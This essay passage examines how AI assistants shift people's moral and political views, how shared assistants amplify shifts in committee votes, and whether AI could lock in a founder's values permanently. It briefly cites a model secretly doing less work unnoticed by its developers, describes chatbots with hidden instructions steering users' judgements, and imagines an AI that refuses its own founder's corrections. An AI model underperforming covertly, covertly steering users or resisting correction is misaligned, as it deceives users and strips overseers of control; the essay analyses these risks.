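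The researchers chose the slant in these experiments, but *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that an ordinary assistant also has to choose which arguments and examples to offer. The assistant's influence may be benign. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six widely used models, and compared those who discussed policy with those who talked about travel. About 44 per cent of the policy group said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier "deliberative polls", in which citizens had debated the same proposals with one another and questioned experts. Unlike those polls, however, the AI conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

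Conversations with an AI may change people's moral judgements. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with an AI a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. One version of the AI argued from rules that nobody may break, and the other from the consequences for everyone's well-being. Each group's judgements moved towards its AI's principles, and most of the difference between the groups remained after two weeks. Because the dilemmas were the same each time, some people may have remembered their earlier conclusions. In a second experiment, though, the shifts carried over to opinions about public policy.

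In a smaller study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults to rate acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot with hidden instructions then argued for leniency if someone's rating was above the midpoint of a nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below. Two weeks later, ratings had moved in the intended direction. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out the possibility that part of this change was the usual tendency of extreme answers to become less extreme, which would also have moved ratings towards the middle.

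Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did the longest follow-up, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They questioned people again five to ten months after AI had tried to change their political opinions.

| Experiment | People at last measurement | Time after using AI | Effect at first | Effect at last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | 1,506 | Same session | About 0.2 standard deviations | Not measured later |
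| Lyu and colleagues | 124 | Two weeks | Groups 0.90 to 0.98 standard deviations apart | 0.53 to 0.73 apart |
| Teng and colleagues | 47 | Two weeks | High ratings down from 7.48 to 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 2,782 | Five to ten months | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points |

The effects are not directly comparable, but about a seventh of the last one, the political effect, remained after ten months, which suggests that two weeks is too short to judge whether a change is permanent. These people had only brief contact with the AI, however. Someone who consults an assistant every day has no ten-month break in which its influence could fade, and none of these experiments shows whether repeated small effects add up.

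AI may also change what people want from one another. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. They made the choice straight after the conversation, so the preference may have been temporary.

### From individuals to institutions

An institution's aims can stay the same even when its staff change their opinions. Tax inspectors can change their minds about taxation and still collect taxes, because the law and their managers require it. The participants in these experiments also had little at stake, whereas an official who has to defend a decision before a court or a hostile committee may examine an assistant's advice more carefully.

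Voting can magnify a small shift if everyone uses the same assistant. If nine committee members each have an independent 45 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, the chance of a majority is 38 per cent. If their assistant raises each member's chance to 55 per cent, the chance of a majority rises to 62 per cent. Individual errors usually cancel out in large groups, but an error shared by all members does not, so the same shift has a larger effect in an assembly of 101 members, where it raises the chance of a majority from about 16 to 84 per cent.

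The findings therefore apply best to a single decision-maker, or to a group that relies on one model and has wide discretion. They apply less well where a charter fixes the aim and opponents can challenge how officials interpret it.

### Permanent rule as a practical aim

Some people want their values to govern others even after their own death. English judges developed a rule against perpetuities in the seventeenth century because landowners kept trying to control who would own their estates generations later. Rulers have had similar ambitions, but after they die, their heirs want other things and officials reinterpret the orders they left.

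Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could remove obstacles to lock-in, in which the present holders of power, or present values, become very hard to change later. An institution's founder could store a detailed account of her values, perhaps as an AI system able to judge new cases as she would. Computers can copy such a record exactly. AI staff could follow it without ageing, and the institution could check them against the original. If no outsider could overthrow it, the institution might pursue the same values for millions of years or longer. The paper argues that this would be technically feasible, not that it is likely or desirable.

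Holden Karnofsky had earlier relied on a similar idea when he argued that this could be the most important century in history. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he listed it among the weakest parts of his case and called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The 2022 paper supplies much of the detailed argument that his discussion lacked.

Its point about copying is strong. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of a record, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of damage in any year, and repairs them annually by comparing them. The record is lost only if at least three copies are damaged in the same year, and the chance of that is about 1 in 100 million.

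The other assumptions are more demanding. The AI must be able to do all the work of running and defending the institution, including maintaining its own machines. Its developers must be able to give it the intended values and confirm that it has them. OpenAI's failure to notice that a model was doing less work shows that developers in 2026 can't reliably do this. The institution must also be stronger than all its rivals combined, or have the agreement of most of the world's major powers.

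Every remaining danger also has to be extremely small. If an institution has a chance h of collapsing in any year, its chance of surviving for T years is

survival = (1 − h)^T

Something with a 1 per cent risk of ending each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the annual risk must be below 0.07 per cent, and for a million years it must be below 7 in 10 million.

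Errors are one reason to doubt that anyone could keep the risk so low. Exact copying preserves a founder's mistakes along with her values, and comparing copies of an AI system won't reveal a flaw they all share. A system that can reason about new cases may reach conclusions she would have rejected, while one that can't will fail when circumstances change.

A state that refuses to change may also lose to a rival that adapts. Finnveden and colleagues can answer that only the state's values need to stay fixed, and that its AI can still improve its weapons and methods. That answer is convincing for values that take few resources to pursue, but a state committed to spending half its income on monuments would be at a disadvantage however good its strategy was.

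If the founder keeps the power to change the AI's instructions, whoever replaces her may inherit that power and use it. To prevent this, she must give up the power herself, and the AI will then refuse her changes too if she later regrets it. Many rulers would probably rather keep control while they live.

These objections make permanent lock-in doubtful, but they give much less reason to doubt that a regime could last for decades. The regime with a 1 per cent annual risk would have an even chance of outliving most of the people who were adults when it began.

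### The argument that only reach has changed

A sceptic could accept most of these examples and still deny that AI changes what actors want. Eugenicists wanted figures on fertility before the London census office had its machines. NASA wanted to survive, as most organisations do, and the council with the cameras already wanted more money. Rulers wanted to stay in power permanently long before AI existed. Even where AI did change people's opinions, most of the measured political effect faded within months.

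A sceptic can also point out that people buy more of something when it becomes cheaper, even if their tastes have not changed. If the cost of watching a suspect falls a thousandfold and the police watch more suspects, the lower cost may fully explain the increase.

Winner accepts that people still choose and act, and that organisations sometimes use means for the ends they began with, though he regards this as the exception. He suggests comparing how much of the American federal budget fits this pattern with how much fits reverse adaptation, but does not make the comparison himself. His examples show that reverse adaptation happens, but not how common it is.

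The sceptic's argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on describing aims very broadly. If the council's aim is "to have money", hardly anything it does could count as a new aim. But the people it governs are affected by narrower aims, such as fining everyone whose wheel touches a white line. The council sets budgets and gives orders to achieve these narrower aims, which can be new even when the motive is old.

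Changes in price also can't explain a preference that remains after the old price returns. Suppose the city loses its cameras after five years, and enforcement costs what it used to. The sceptic is right about that city if it goes back to its original number of wardens. But if it hires twice as many so it can keep fining people for offences it used to ignore, the cameras have changed what it wants.
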